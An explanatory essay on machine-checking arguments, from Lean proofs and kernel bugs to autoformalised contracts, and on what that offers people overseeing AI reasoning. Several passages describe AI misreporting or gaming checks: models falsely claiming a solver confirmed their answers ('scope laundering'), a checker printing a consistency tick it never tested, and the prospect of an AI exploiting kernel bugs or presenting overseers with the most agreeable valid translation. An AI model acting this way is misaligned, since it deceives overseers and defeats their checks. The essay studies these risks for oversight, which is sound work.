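# Can informal arguments be checked by machine, and would that help people oversee AI reasoning?

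## What would it mean to check an informal argument by machine?

An argument is a set of statements, the premises, that someone offers in support of another statement, the conclusion. In a mathematical proof the premises guarantee the conclusion, and computer programs have been able to confirm this step by step for about half a century. Most arguments that people act on are informal, meaning that they give reasons in ordinary language that support the conclusion without proving it. Examples include the arguments in a court judgment, a doctor's recommendation or a plan for a new road.

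AI systems now write informal arguments on almost any subject, and an overseer, which may be a person or an organization, has to decide whether to accept their conclusions. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a structured argument by fixed rules, without judging its subject matter. Mathematicians already have very good checkers. Whether an overseer could have a similar checker for policy or medicine depends on what the overseer wants checked, because "checking an argument" can mean several tasks, and machines can do only some of them.

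### A speed limit, and two kinds of inference

Suppose a city asks an AI adviser about its main roads, and the adviser recommends cutting the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. This invented exchange follows:

- Argument A: injuries fell 20% in a similar city after such a cut, so cut the limit.
- Objection B: that city acted after an unusually bad year, so injuries would have fallen anyway.
- Reply C: similar roads without the cut saw no fall.
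- Objection D: the cut costs residents time, so do not cut the limit.

B attacks the step from "injuries fell after the cut" to "the cut works", not the 20% figure. Injury counts vary by chance, so an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one, whatever the council does. C contradicts B's claim that injuries would have fallen anyway. D is not about injuries, so a resident could accept everything in A and C and still put forward D.

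Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion is true in every possible situation where all its premises are true. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The argument "Every road in the city is private, and the ring road is in the city, so the ring road is private" is valid, but it is unsound if any road in the city is public.

Argument A is not valid, since injuries could have fallen elsewhere and the cut could still be a bad idea here. It becomes valid with two extra premises: that whatever preceded a fall in injuries in a similar city will reduce injuries here, and that the city should do whatever reduces injuries. But nobody should believe either premise. The second implies that the city should ban all traffic. The doubt about whether the conclusion follows has become doubt about the premises, and B and D can be used as objections to them.

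As the adviser put it, A is a defeasible inference, meaning that it is reasonable on present information but may be withdrawn when more arrives. B weakens it and C restores some of its strength. New information can't weaken a valid deductive inference, because a conclusion that follows from some premises also follows from those premises plus any others. This difference largely determines what a machine can check.

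### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs. Every step of a proof must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems by one of a fixed list of rules. A small program at the centre of Lean, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. This check requires no expertise in the subject and doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. The kernel rejects deliberate and accidental errors alike, so a reader who trusts it doesn't need to trust the proof's author.

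Even the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has been checked by machine. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to repair, and the corrected proof appeared in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* presented the first complete machine-checked version. Dozens of copies of Claude, the company's AI model, wrote it in 11 days. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

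Nobody could referee a text of that size by reading it, and the agents did make mistakes. A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, describes a lemma that one agent approved on the last day and another then found to be false, by computing a case that the first had checked only by argument. Referees worry about such mistakes in human collaborations, but here they could only delay the work, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma.

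That holds as long as the kernel has no bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a bogus AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. It passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, an independently written checker. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and argued that independent checking still works if people keep both programs up to date. Paulson (2026), writing about the same episode two days earlier in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was more sceptical. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

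Paulson's point about the track record is fair, though a current copy of nanoda would have caught this one. The defences have also improved since. De Moura (2026) reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has its own machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent and that the compiler works. Some people worry that an AI might look for a kernel bug because that is easier than finding a proof. Breitner, who supervised the writing of con-leche, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent do this without being asked.

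A reader also has to know which signal to check. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) displayed a very short "proof" of the theorem with Lean's blue tick marks beside it. The "proof" exploited a mismatch between the logical definition of a text operation and its compiled code. The kernel was not at fault, and a command that lists a theorem's axioms exposed the problem. It showed a fourth axiom besides Lean's three standard ones, which made the result depend on the compiler being right. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms.

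Even a perfect kernel can check only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean cannot determine whether that statement is the intended one. For example, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem and compile without errors. They are false because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In Anthropic's case, people wrote the one-line goal, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that human experts check.

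For other theorems the statement is far longer. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a complete Lean version, which dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. Mathematicians also learned about their own literature from the work, which turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that needed resolving. But the statement alone rests on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and as of November Xena had not heard of anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups.

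According to Xena, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof went through. If one of them had picked out the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and have no proof. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because it would miss a definition that was too broad. Extra entries do not make a list incomplete. So one of the most thoroughly checked arguments in mathematics still relies on an informal argument that its definitions are right.

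### Five things to check

| What to check | Asked of the speed-limit exchange | Can a machine decide it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Does every objection have a target? Does any claim support itself in a circle? | Yes, once someone has written the structure down |
| Inference | Does "cut the limit" follow from the premises by the chosen rules? | Yes, given a formal version, exact rules and the steps |
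| Fidelity | Does the formal version mean what the adviser's sentence meant? | No |
| Truth of the premises | Did injuries fall by 20%? Was the other city similar? | No, apart from calculations and look-ups |
| Omission | Did the adviser leave out something that matters, such as D? | No |

A machine can check an argument's inferences if someone supplies the proof, but finding a proof is harder. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every argument in first-order logic (the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether it is valid. Proof checkers avoid this problem by requiring the prover to write out the steps.

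A machine can apply rules for defeasible reasoning as exactly as it applies rules of deduction. But the check gives less assurance, because defeasible rules, unlike deductive ones, sometimes lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

Fidelity is hard to check exactly because one side of the comparison is in ordinary language. A program can confirm that two formal statements match, as Anthropic's did, but someone must first judge that one of them captures the meaning of the original wording. In Argument A, "similar" could mean similar in size, traffic or road design, and a translator has to choose. People and language models both make mistakes in these judgments.

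Mathematicians hardly have to worry about whether their premises are true, because they start from a few agreed axioms. In the speed-limit exchange, nearly every premise is a claim about the world. A program can look up a table of injuries and work out the percentage, but someone who knows the police has to judge whether they recorded injuries in the same way in both years.

Checking for omissions is the one job with no counterpart in deduction. Extra premises cannot make a valid step invalid, so facts left out of a complete proof cannot undermine it. A defeasible argument can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. An adviser who wanted the lower limit could present A, B and C, all accurate, and never mention residents' time. C also leaves something out, since it answers B only if the comparison roads had also just had a bad year, and nobody in the exchange says whether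 they had. A program can compare an argument with a list of points it ought to cover, but a person has to write the list and may not think of the missing consideration.

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) goes further and suggests that most of what people care about, including love, could be expressed mathematically. If that is right, and a formal language could state how much residents' time is worth against a broken leg, a machine could check whether a recommendation follows from those weights. But the weights would still be premises, and the kernel would accept any other weights too.

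### Why checking should be easier than producing

An overseer can test an adviser's conclusion by working through the problem again, but not when the adviser is an AI that knows the subject better or works a thousand times faster. The overseer then needs a way to recognise a good answer that takes less skill than finding one.

Formal proof offers this to an unusual degree. Miranda describes a division of labour in which a person checks the statement, which is short, and the machine checks the proof, which is long. Most of the work falls on the prover. Formalizing Wiles's 129 pages produced 13 million lines and took about six billion tokens (word fragments) of AI output. Checking the result also took a lot of memory. Xena describes running out on an ordinary machine and borrowing one from Anthropic with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. But an overseer can buy more memory, and can run the check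 without understanding the number theory.

Informal arguments, by contrast, are often easier to make than to check. Objection B takes one sentence to make, but testing it requires getting several years of injury counts from another city and deciding what an ordinary year there looks like. An AI that can write fifty plausible objections in a minute could give an overseer more than they can check without making any false statements.

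One response is to ask the AI for different kinds of evidence in different fields. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher propose that an AI should support each answer with evidence that people or other programs can check without trusting the AI. The form of the evidence should suit the field, the user and the use. Mathematics would call for formal proofs, and law or science for structured, defeasible arguments. They prefer such evidence to a model's account of how it reasoned, which research has often found to be unfaithful.

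The mathematical example is to determine whether N = 474,397,531 is prime. The slow method tries possible divisors up to the square root, about 21,781. Claude instead produced a certificate, which consists of the factorisation of N − 1 (2 × 3 × 5 × 251³) and a "witness", 46,305,020. The checker confirms that the witness raised to the power N − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by N, and that the remainder is not 1 if the exponent is first divided by 2, 3, 5 or 251. The powers of the witness therefore leave N − 1 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with N, and this is possible only if N is prime. The check takes a few hundred multiplications. Claude then wrote a Lean proof for a user who doubted the theory behind the certificate.

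The legal example is a US Supreme Court case, Acheson Hotels v. Laufer, about whether a disability-rights tester could sue a hotel where she never meant to stay. Claude extracted 40 arguments from 164 pages of briefs, with 52 links marking attacks and 40 marking support, then wrote a short program to verify its own graph. The program confirmed that all 92 links join arguments that exist, but this checks only the graph's structure, and Claude added that the legal accuracy needed an expert. The program also printed a tick for "temporal consistency", meaning that no argument attacks one from a brief not yet filed. However, the code as Bowers and Ludäscher published it never compares the filing order of any two briefs, so the tick appears whatever the graph contains.

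## Can an everyday argument be turned into logic and checked like a proof?

A proof checker needs a formal statement and formal steps, so the most direct way to check Argument A is to translate it into logic. Besides its logical words, first-order logic has names for things and predicates for their properties and relations. Let *h* be the city that asked for advice and *s* the city where injuries fell. The argument then has three premises:

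1. Similar(s, h): city s is similar to city h.
2. Cut(s): city s cut its limit from 50 to 30 km/h.
3. Fell(s): injuries in city s then fell.

The conclusion is Should(h), meaning that city h should cut its limit. No checker will accept this, because "Should" appears nowhere in the premises and the program has no idea what the word means. Two unstated premises, narrower versions of the ones that made Argument A valid in ordinary language, close the gap:

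4. For all x and y, if Similar(x, y), Cut(x) and Fell(x), then Helps(y): if injuries fell in one city after a cut, a cut would reduce them in any similar city.
5. For all y, if Helps(y), then Should(y): any city where a cut would reduce injuries should make the cut.

If we substitute s for x and h for y in premise 4, we get Helps(h), and premise 5 then gives Should(h). The proof is now valid, but the dispute is again about the added premises, since B denies premise 4 and D denies premise 5.

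The adviser can weaken the disputed premises by adding conditions. Premise 4 becomes more believable with the condition "and injuries would not have fallen anyway", but the proof then needs a further premise that they would not have, and Reply C is the evidence for it. Premise 5 can have the condition "and the burden on residents does not outweigh the benefits", but the adviser must then assert that it doesn't, which the resident behind D denies. Such repairs are always possible, because any argument becomes valid if someone adds the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". We therefore can't judge how good an argument was from the validity of its repaired version. The useful result is the list of added premises, which a critic can use to see what the adviser has to defend.

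Safety engineers face the same choice. They often reason that they searched adequately for hazards and dealt with every hazard they found, so they have dealt with all hazards. Changing the first premise to "we found every hazard" makes the argument deductive, but Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020) reports, drawing on case studies in a proof assistant, that real-life debates seem to need missing premises even more than philosophical arguments do.

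The translation also lost the size of the drop, since Fell(s) is true whether injuries fell by 1% or 20%. A richer encoding could keep the number, but the checker would not have flagged that it was missing.

### One word, two meanings

Graydon uses a small program to show how a valid derivation can reach a false conclusion even when every premise looks true. The program is written in Prolog, a language that derives new statements from facts and rules. The facts are that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are adjacent to rivers. The rule is that if X is a Z, and Z is adjacent to Y, then X is adjacent to Y. From these, Prolog derives that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river.

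The argument uses "bank" in two senses, one for a financial institution like the Desert Bank and one for the earth beside a river. Logicians call this fault equivocation, and Aristotle described it in about 350 BCE. Prolog can't detect it because the program contains only one symbol, "bank", and the derivation uses that symbol correctly. The derivation would fail if each sense had its own symbol, but someone has to notice that two are needed.

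A reviewer who reads the premises one at a time may also miss a word that changes meaning between them, since each premise is true in the sense that first comes to mind. Graydon therefore argues that people can't review only the premises and leave the rest to the machine, because they have to see how the argument uses each one. For example, a figure for how long a program takes to run may be accurate only if nothing interrupts the program.

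The word "similar" could cause the same problem in the speed-limit argument. The adviser might support premise 1 with population figures, while premise 4 is plausible only if "similar" means having similar roads and traffic, and the proof would still pass.

### Gödel's ontological argument

An argument about speed limits is a hard test because nobody offers one as a proof. Some philosophers do try to write proofs, and state their premises carefully. In the seventeenth century, Leibniz hoped that two philosophers in a dispute would one day sit down and say "Let us calculate", using a single universal language. Benzmüller (2017), in *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction*, observes that logicians have instead produced a growing "zoo" of rival logics, so anyone who formalises an argument must first choose one.

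Benzmüller solves this by defining the other logics inside classical higher-order logic, which can make general statements about properties as well as things, and which existing provers can handle. Modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", is the important one here. "Necessarily p" becomes "p is true in every possible world reachable from this one".

The best-known test case is an ontological argument, an attempt to prove that God exists from definitions and abstract principles alone, which the logician Kurt Gödel left in notes dated 1970. It takes the idea of a "positive" property as undefined. The logician Dana Scott's version has five axioms:

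- Either a property or its negation is positive, but not both.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily entails is also positive.
- Being Godlike, which means having every positive property, is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

The last axiom needs two definitions. An essence of a thing is a property that the thing has and that necessarily entails all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences necessarily has an instance.

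The proof first shows that a Godlike being is possible. If nothing could have a certain property, then that property entails every property, including its own negation, because a statement about all members of an empty class is trivially true. If the property were positive, its negation would be positive too, which the first axiom forbids. So every positive property, including being Godlike, could have an instance. The proof then shows that being Godlike is an essence of any Godlike being. Such a being also has necessary existence, because that property is positive. Given a modest assumption about how possible worlds connect, if a Godlike being exists in one possible world, then one exists in ours, and necessarily so.

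In his 1970 notes, Gödel omitted the requirement that a thing must have any property that counts as its essence. Scholars took this for an oversight, but it makes his premises contradict each other. Without the requirement, "being different from itself" is an essence of everything, because it entails every property. A thing could then have necessary existence only if something was different from itself, so nothing could have it. Yet necessary existence is positive by the fifth axiom, and every positive property could have an instance.

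An automated prover found the contradiction. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) names LEO-II as the prover in the early studies of Gödel's and Scott's versions. According to *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller, 2022), Scott added the missing clause because it seemed natural and did not know that it repaired anything. Finding the contradiction is probably the clearest success for machine checking in philosophy, since people can accept the result without agreeing on what "positive" means.

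Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, used Nitpick, a program that searches for small models, to confirm that the axioms of Scott's version are consistent. They then proved the theorems with LEO-II and another prover, Satallax, and rebuilt the proof in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle. They also found that the proof works in a weaker modal logic than S5. Critics had used S5's strong principles against Gödel.

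But in 1987 the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out that Scott's axioms also imply "modal collapse", the claim that whatever is true is necessarily true. Suppose it is raining. A Godlike being then has the property of existing while it rains, and its essence necessarily entails all its properties, including that one. Since a Godlike being exists in every possible world, it rains in every possible world. The same argument works for any other truth.

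Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject or amend the axioms. *Computer-Supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) confirms by machine that amended versions by C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting avoid the collapse. It also mentions Srećko Kovač's view that Gödel intended the collapse. The provers can't settle whether this consequence is acceptable.

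Benzmüller later used the same tools to look for simpler versions, and found one with three axioms and no modal collapse. The axioms are that being different from itself is not positive, that any property that a positive property entails is positive, and that being Godlike is positive. The proof now takes only a few lines. If nothing were Godlike, it would be trivially true that everything Godlike is different from itself. Being different from itself would then be positive by the second and third axioms, which contradicts the first. Hence something is Godlike.

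Benzmüller leaves it to philosophers and theologians to say whether this makes the argument more persuasive, but arguably it makes the argument less persuasive. The first two axioms already guarantee that every positive property has an instance, and the third says that being Godlike is a positive property, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can see which axiom to doubt. Kirchner and colleagues recall that Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta made a similar discovery about Anselm's much older ontological argument, when a prover showed that one of the three premises in their reconstruction was enough to give the conclusion. In *Computational Metaphysics*, Rushby asks what assumptions such proofs make, whether anyone believes them and what the proofs really establish. He notes that formal work on safety raises the same questions.

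### Seven versions of Lowe's argument

The philosopher E. J. Lowe's argument is a better test of translation than Scott's, because Lowe wrote it in English while Scott had already written his axioms in symbols. Lowe defined God as a necessary concrete being and reasoned as follows. Some abstract beings, such as numbers, exist necessarily. All abstract beings are dependent, and dependent beings depend for their existence on independent ones. Something must explain why a dependent being exists. A dependent being can't explain its own existence, and only the beings it depends on can explain it. No contingent being (one that might not have existed) can explain a necessary one. So a necessary concrete being exists.

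Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, in *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics*, reconstructed this argument in Isabelle in seven rounds.

| Round | What they changed | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Translated Lowe's eight premises as directly as they could | No |
| 2 | Added that abstract things are necessarily abstract, that concrete things exist, and that whatever is true is necessarily possible | Yes |
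| 3 | Dropped the round 2 additions and Lowe's last three premises; made "explains" the reverse of "depends on"; added that whatever is necessary is true | Yes |
| 4 | Dropped explanation; added that if x depends on y, then necessarily x exists only if y does | Yes |
| 5 | Treated "necessary" as a plain label, without possible worlds; made "explains" the reverse of "depends on" again | Yes, in first-order logic |
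| 6 | Read "necessary concrete being" as "necessarily concrete being"; called a being necessary if it is necessarily abstract or necessarily concrete | Yes, if whatever is necessary is true |
| 7 | Changed that definition to "necessarily either abstract or concrete" | Yes, with the first and third additions from round 2 |

In round 1, Nitpick produced a countermodel, a small imaginary universe where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In it, something abstract in one world was concrete in another, as if the number seven could have been a stone. Ruling that out led to a new countermodel, in which things were concrete in worlds where they did not exist. Both gaps are easy to miss in Lowe's English, and closing them accounted for two of the three premises added in round 2.

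From round 3 on, it is less clear that the argument is still Lowe's. Lowe wrote that explanation is not simply the reverse of dependence, but rounds 3, 5, 6 and 7 all assume that it is. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller suggest that round 3 may be the closest to Lowe's original, which is hard to reconcile with his remark. They concede that round 6 arguably no longer interprets Lowe's text at all. They use round 5 to challenge Lowe's claim that the argument depends on modal logic, but Lowe had defined a necessary being as one that exists in every possible world. A defender could say that round 5 avoids modal logic only by removing the modal part of Lowe's argument.

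Even the consistency checks need care. For round 7, Nitpick showed that the premises are consistent by producing a universe with one object and two worlds, neither of which is reachable from itself or the other. "Necessarily" means "in every reachable world", so in this universe every statement is necessarily true. The premise that something is necessarily abstract is true there, although nothing is abstract. This example gives no reason to think that the premises could all be true in a universe like ours.

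Machine checking showed that the direct translation of Lowe's argument is invalid and that six other translations are valid. It could not determine which of the six Lowe meant, if any. None of the six rebuts the view that numbers depend on nothing, or the view that there are no numbers.

### Gewirth's argument for a moral principle

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to prove a moral principle, so his argument is closer to the contested questions an AI adviser might face. His Principle of Generic Consistency is related to the golden rule. Roughly, he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that action requires, must therefore claim a right to them, and, to be consistent, must grant every other agent the same right.

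*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) presents a machine encoding of Gewirth's ethical theory. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the encoding uses an extended logic of conditional obligation, and automated provers helped find and fix some minor problems in Gewirth's reasoning.

A logic of obligation has rules for "ought" but none for "purpose", "good" or "freedom". Any formalisation therefore has to add premises that connect them: that people who act for a purpose regard it as good, that every purpose requires freedom and well-being, and that valuing these commits an agent to the view that others ought not to interfere. The third premise is the contentious one. A critic can agree that she needs freedom to act and still deny that anyone owes it to her. The provers can confirm that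 Gewirth's conclusion follows from premises that include this one, but this gives her no reason to accept it.

### Choosing between translations

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call their method computational hermeneutics, after the theory of interpretation. An interpreter decides which sentences belong to the argument and which should follow from which, chooses a logic, translates the sentences and runs the provers, then revises whatever failed and tries again. The translations depend on each other because the test is whether the whole argument works. The process can require hundreds of attempts, which would take weeks or months with pen and paper. It stops at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, when the text and formulas fit together well enough that further changes bring no real improvement.

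This is mostly a procedure, and two careful people could follow it from the same page of Lowe to different formulas. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller do not claim that their seventh version of Lowe's argument is the best, and they invite readers to continue until they reach an equilibrium of their own. In a later paper, *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), they say that they are still working towards clearly defined rules for when to stop.

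The method also assumes that the conclusion follows from the premises, and it discards translations that make the argument invalid. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this kind of assumption the principle of charity. It makes sense for someone trying to understand Lowe, but an overseer most needs to know whether the argument is invalid. The method can't show this, because it always turns a bad argument into a good one with unstated premises. Argument A, for example, would pass with premises 4 and 5 filled in.

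The 2019 paper adds a constraint that would help here, which is that translations of related arguments must preserve the relations between them. A version of the speed-limit exchange in which B no longer conflicts with A would therefore be a bad translation. But many versions could still meet this constraint. In 2019, people had to write the first rough translation and think of the missing premises. An AI that can write millions of lines of Lean could probably do both, and could then show the overseer whichever valid version looks most agreeable.

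*Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument* holds that it is unreasonable to expect mechanical decisions about substantive arguments. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller come closest to answering this with two tests borrowed from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. The first, reliability, rejects a translation of a sentence into logic if it makes intuitively incorrect arguments valid. The second, ambitiousness, prefers the translation that makes the most intuitively correct arguments valid.

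These are real criteria of adequacy, and a prover can do much of the work of applying them. The reliability criterion would even catch the mistake in the Desert Bank example, where using one symbol for both kinds of bank makes a plainly bad argument valid. But the prover shows only that the formalised argument is valid. A person has to recognise that the original is bad, which is easy for anyone who knows what a bank is, but much harder for an overseer who is relying on the AI because the subject is unfamiliar.

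## How often does the translation into logic go wrong?

People translated the philosophers' arguments by hand, over repeated attempts. Language models can now turn a paragraph of ordinary English into formulas within seconds, a task that researchers call autoformalisation. The usual system pairs the model with a solver such as Z3, a program that looks for a situation in which every formula in a set is true. The model writes the premises as formulas and adds the denial of the conclusion. If Z3 proves that no situation makes all of these true, the conclusion follows from the premises. If Z3 can't run the formulas, the system returns the error message to the model, which tries again, up to a fixed limit.

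These repairs fix errors in grammar but not in meaning. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes programs that fail to run from programs that run but encode the wrong problem. The second kind triggers no error message, so nothing prompts the model to repair it.

The solver can't detect the mistake either. Its guarantee covers only the formulas it received, not the sentence a person wrote, as Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues point out in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of 121 works. When the model mistranslates and the error goes undetected, the system produces what they call a "confidently wrong certificate". They think this is worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a prediction without one would not.

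### One road rule, several formulas

Suppose a council adopts the rule "Drivers must not exceed 30 km/h near schools and hospitals at night." A translator has to decide whether "at night" limits the whole rule or only the part about hospitals. "Near" is vague, so the translator must either pick a distance the council never specified or leave "near" as an undefined symbol and let somebody else decide which streets it covers. "Must not" causes a different problem, because first-order logic has no symbol for obligation. The obvious formula amounts to "no driver exceeds 30 km/h near a school at night". That formula describes what drivers do, so one speeding driver makes it false, but the council's rule stays in force when someone breaks it.

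Words like "every" and "some" cause errors of scope, which are mistakes about which word governs the other. "Every student passed some exam" normally means that each student passed at least one exam, but it can also mean that they all passed the same one. The formulas for these two readings contain the same symbols in a different order.

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives three acceptable formulas for even the normal reading of this sentence. One links students to exams by a relation, "passed". Another gives each student a single property, "passed some exam", and so can't represent which exam it was. A third introduces grades and treats passing as getting a sufficient one. Nothing in the sentence favours any of these. The right choice depends on what the other sentences in the argument are about, which a translator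 working one sentence at a time can't know.

Brunello and colleagues define a complete formalisation as a formula together with its vocabulary, the intended meaning of each symbol, and any background assumptions. Most systems output only the formula. A reader then guesses from a name like "Cube" that the symbol means "is a cube", although the solver would treat the formula the same way if the symbol were P.

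Some claims must be made more precise before anyone can translate them into logic. For the sentence "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025", Kekatos and colleagues ask which population, exact dates, measure and revision of the data it refers to. Professional fact-checkers routinely settle such questions, but the survey found no formal specification of this step in any of the 121 works.

An error rate for these translations is hard to define. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sameness of meaning, which no program can compute, from the practical test researchers use in its place. Different studies use different tests, so their error rates are comparable only if the tests are.

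### Five models translate contracts

For legal text, Kekatos and colleagues point to *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), which used passages from non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a statement that the passage might entail, contradict or leave open ("neutral"). The original labels reflected how a reader would ordinarily interpret a contract. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, which changed 109 labels. In 89 of these, the new label was "neutral", mostly because the inference needed an assumption that the contract didn't state. For example, one agreement covers information regardless of the form in which someone discloses or records it. Most readers would conclude that this includes information passed on by word of mouth, but a solver can't reach that conclusion without a premise that speech is a form of disclosure.

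They then enlarged the set to 610 examples and tested five language models in several ways. The table gives the percentage of correct labels when each model answered directly, when it answered by reasoning over its own formulas, and when Z3 determined the label from those formulas. The last column gives the percentage of examples where the model's code was still unusable after three rounds of repair.

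| Model | Simply answered | Reasoned over its own formulas | Z3 decided | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 48%. Four of the five models were less accurate with the solver than when asked directly. Unusable code explains part of this, but Claude's code always ran in the end, and a quarter of its answers were still wrong. Z3 is very unlikely to have made errors of inference, so the errors must come from the formulas or the human labels. All five models are well behind the best now available, so today's error rates may be much lower.

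Some of the faulty formulas contained premises the model had made up. One clause required each party to return materials on request, and the question was whether the recipient could keep some of the information afterwards. The model added axioms about permissions, duties to return things and obligations that continue after the contract ends, none of which had any basis in the clause. In a sense it was following instructions, since the prompt asked for explicit background assumptions. Without such assumptions, the solver can derive almost nothing from a contract. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody has a clear rule for which assumptions a translator may add.

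The results look better in the column where the models reasoned over their own formulas. But although the prompt asked each model to produce its answer by running the solver, the models often reported that the statement was entailed or contradicted when a real run of Z3 on the same formulas gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" and found it in every model, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% if unusable code is left out). An overseer should therefore give no weight to an AI's statement that a solver confirmed its reasoning, unless the overseer or someone they trust ran the solver.

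### Why 99% and 89% can both be right

In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) worked with text that is less precise than contracts, including debate handbooks, newspaper opinion pieces and arguments written by language models. In their system, a model rewrites each argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, adding any unstated premises. The model then translates the list into first-order logic, and a solver tests whether the argument is valid. If it is, the model translates the formulas back into English, and a model acting as judge compares the result with the original text. If the argument fails either test, the system tries again.

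A human expert checked 209 of the translations from rewritten premises into formulas and rated 207 (99%) correct. The corresponding figure for the judge was about 89%.

The 99% figure applies to a step that comes after most of the difficult work. By then the model has rewritten the author's prose as short, explicit sentences, such as "Contraception prevents the development of a potential human being", which can be translated into logic almost word for word. If that rewriting distorted the argument, an accurate translation of the distorted version still counts as correct.

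The 89% does concern the original text, but it measures the judge's accuracy, not the system's. The judge compared two reconstructions of the same argument and chose the more faithful one or declared a tie, and the expert agreed with about 89% of these decisions. A judge can correctly choose the better of two reconstructions even when both are bad. So neither figure measures how many arguments kept their meaning in translation.

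Another of their comparisons shows that a solver can approve every reconstruction from two systems even when one system is much less faithful than the other. An older system, built for reviews of scientific papers, produced only reconstructions that passed the validity test, as did the new system. When the judge compared the two systems' reconstructions, it preferred the older system's only 21% of the time, excluding ties.

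One worked example shows how this happens. The original argument is that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, which also prevents the development of a potential human being, and that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill. The first reconstruction passed the solver's check, but the judge rejected it because one premise covered anything that prevents the development of a potential human being, including abstinence. The formulas also used one symbol for both "we allow" and "we should allow", which erased the step from what people do to what they ought to do. The second reconstruction corrected both faults, and the judge passed it as accurate and complete.

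But the morning-after pill had disappeared. The system had deleted it from the first version because an extra case adds nothing to a deductive proof, and the second version never mentioned it. In the original argument, it had made the analogy stronger. The final version also depends on premises that the model supplied, as these reconstructions usually do. Across the 3,175 arguments in the resulting dataset, on average about 41% of an argument's premises were unstated in the original.

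The same difficulty affects attempts to detect fallacies by translating an argument and having a solver test whether it is valid, one of the applications that Brunello and colleagues list. This works for a purely logical mistake like "If it is snowing, it is cold; it is cold; so it is snowing". But it can't distinguish a hasty generalisation, such as condemning all dogs because one bit you, from a reasonable inference based on a large sample. Both are invalid as stated, and an added premise can make either valid, as it did with Argument A. Ryu and colleagues therefore have a language model look for fallacies before translation. In the abortion example, the model reported a false equivalence, but the system still produced a valid argument.

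### A success with company accounts

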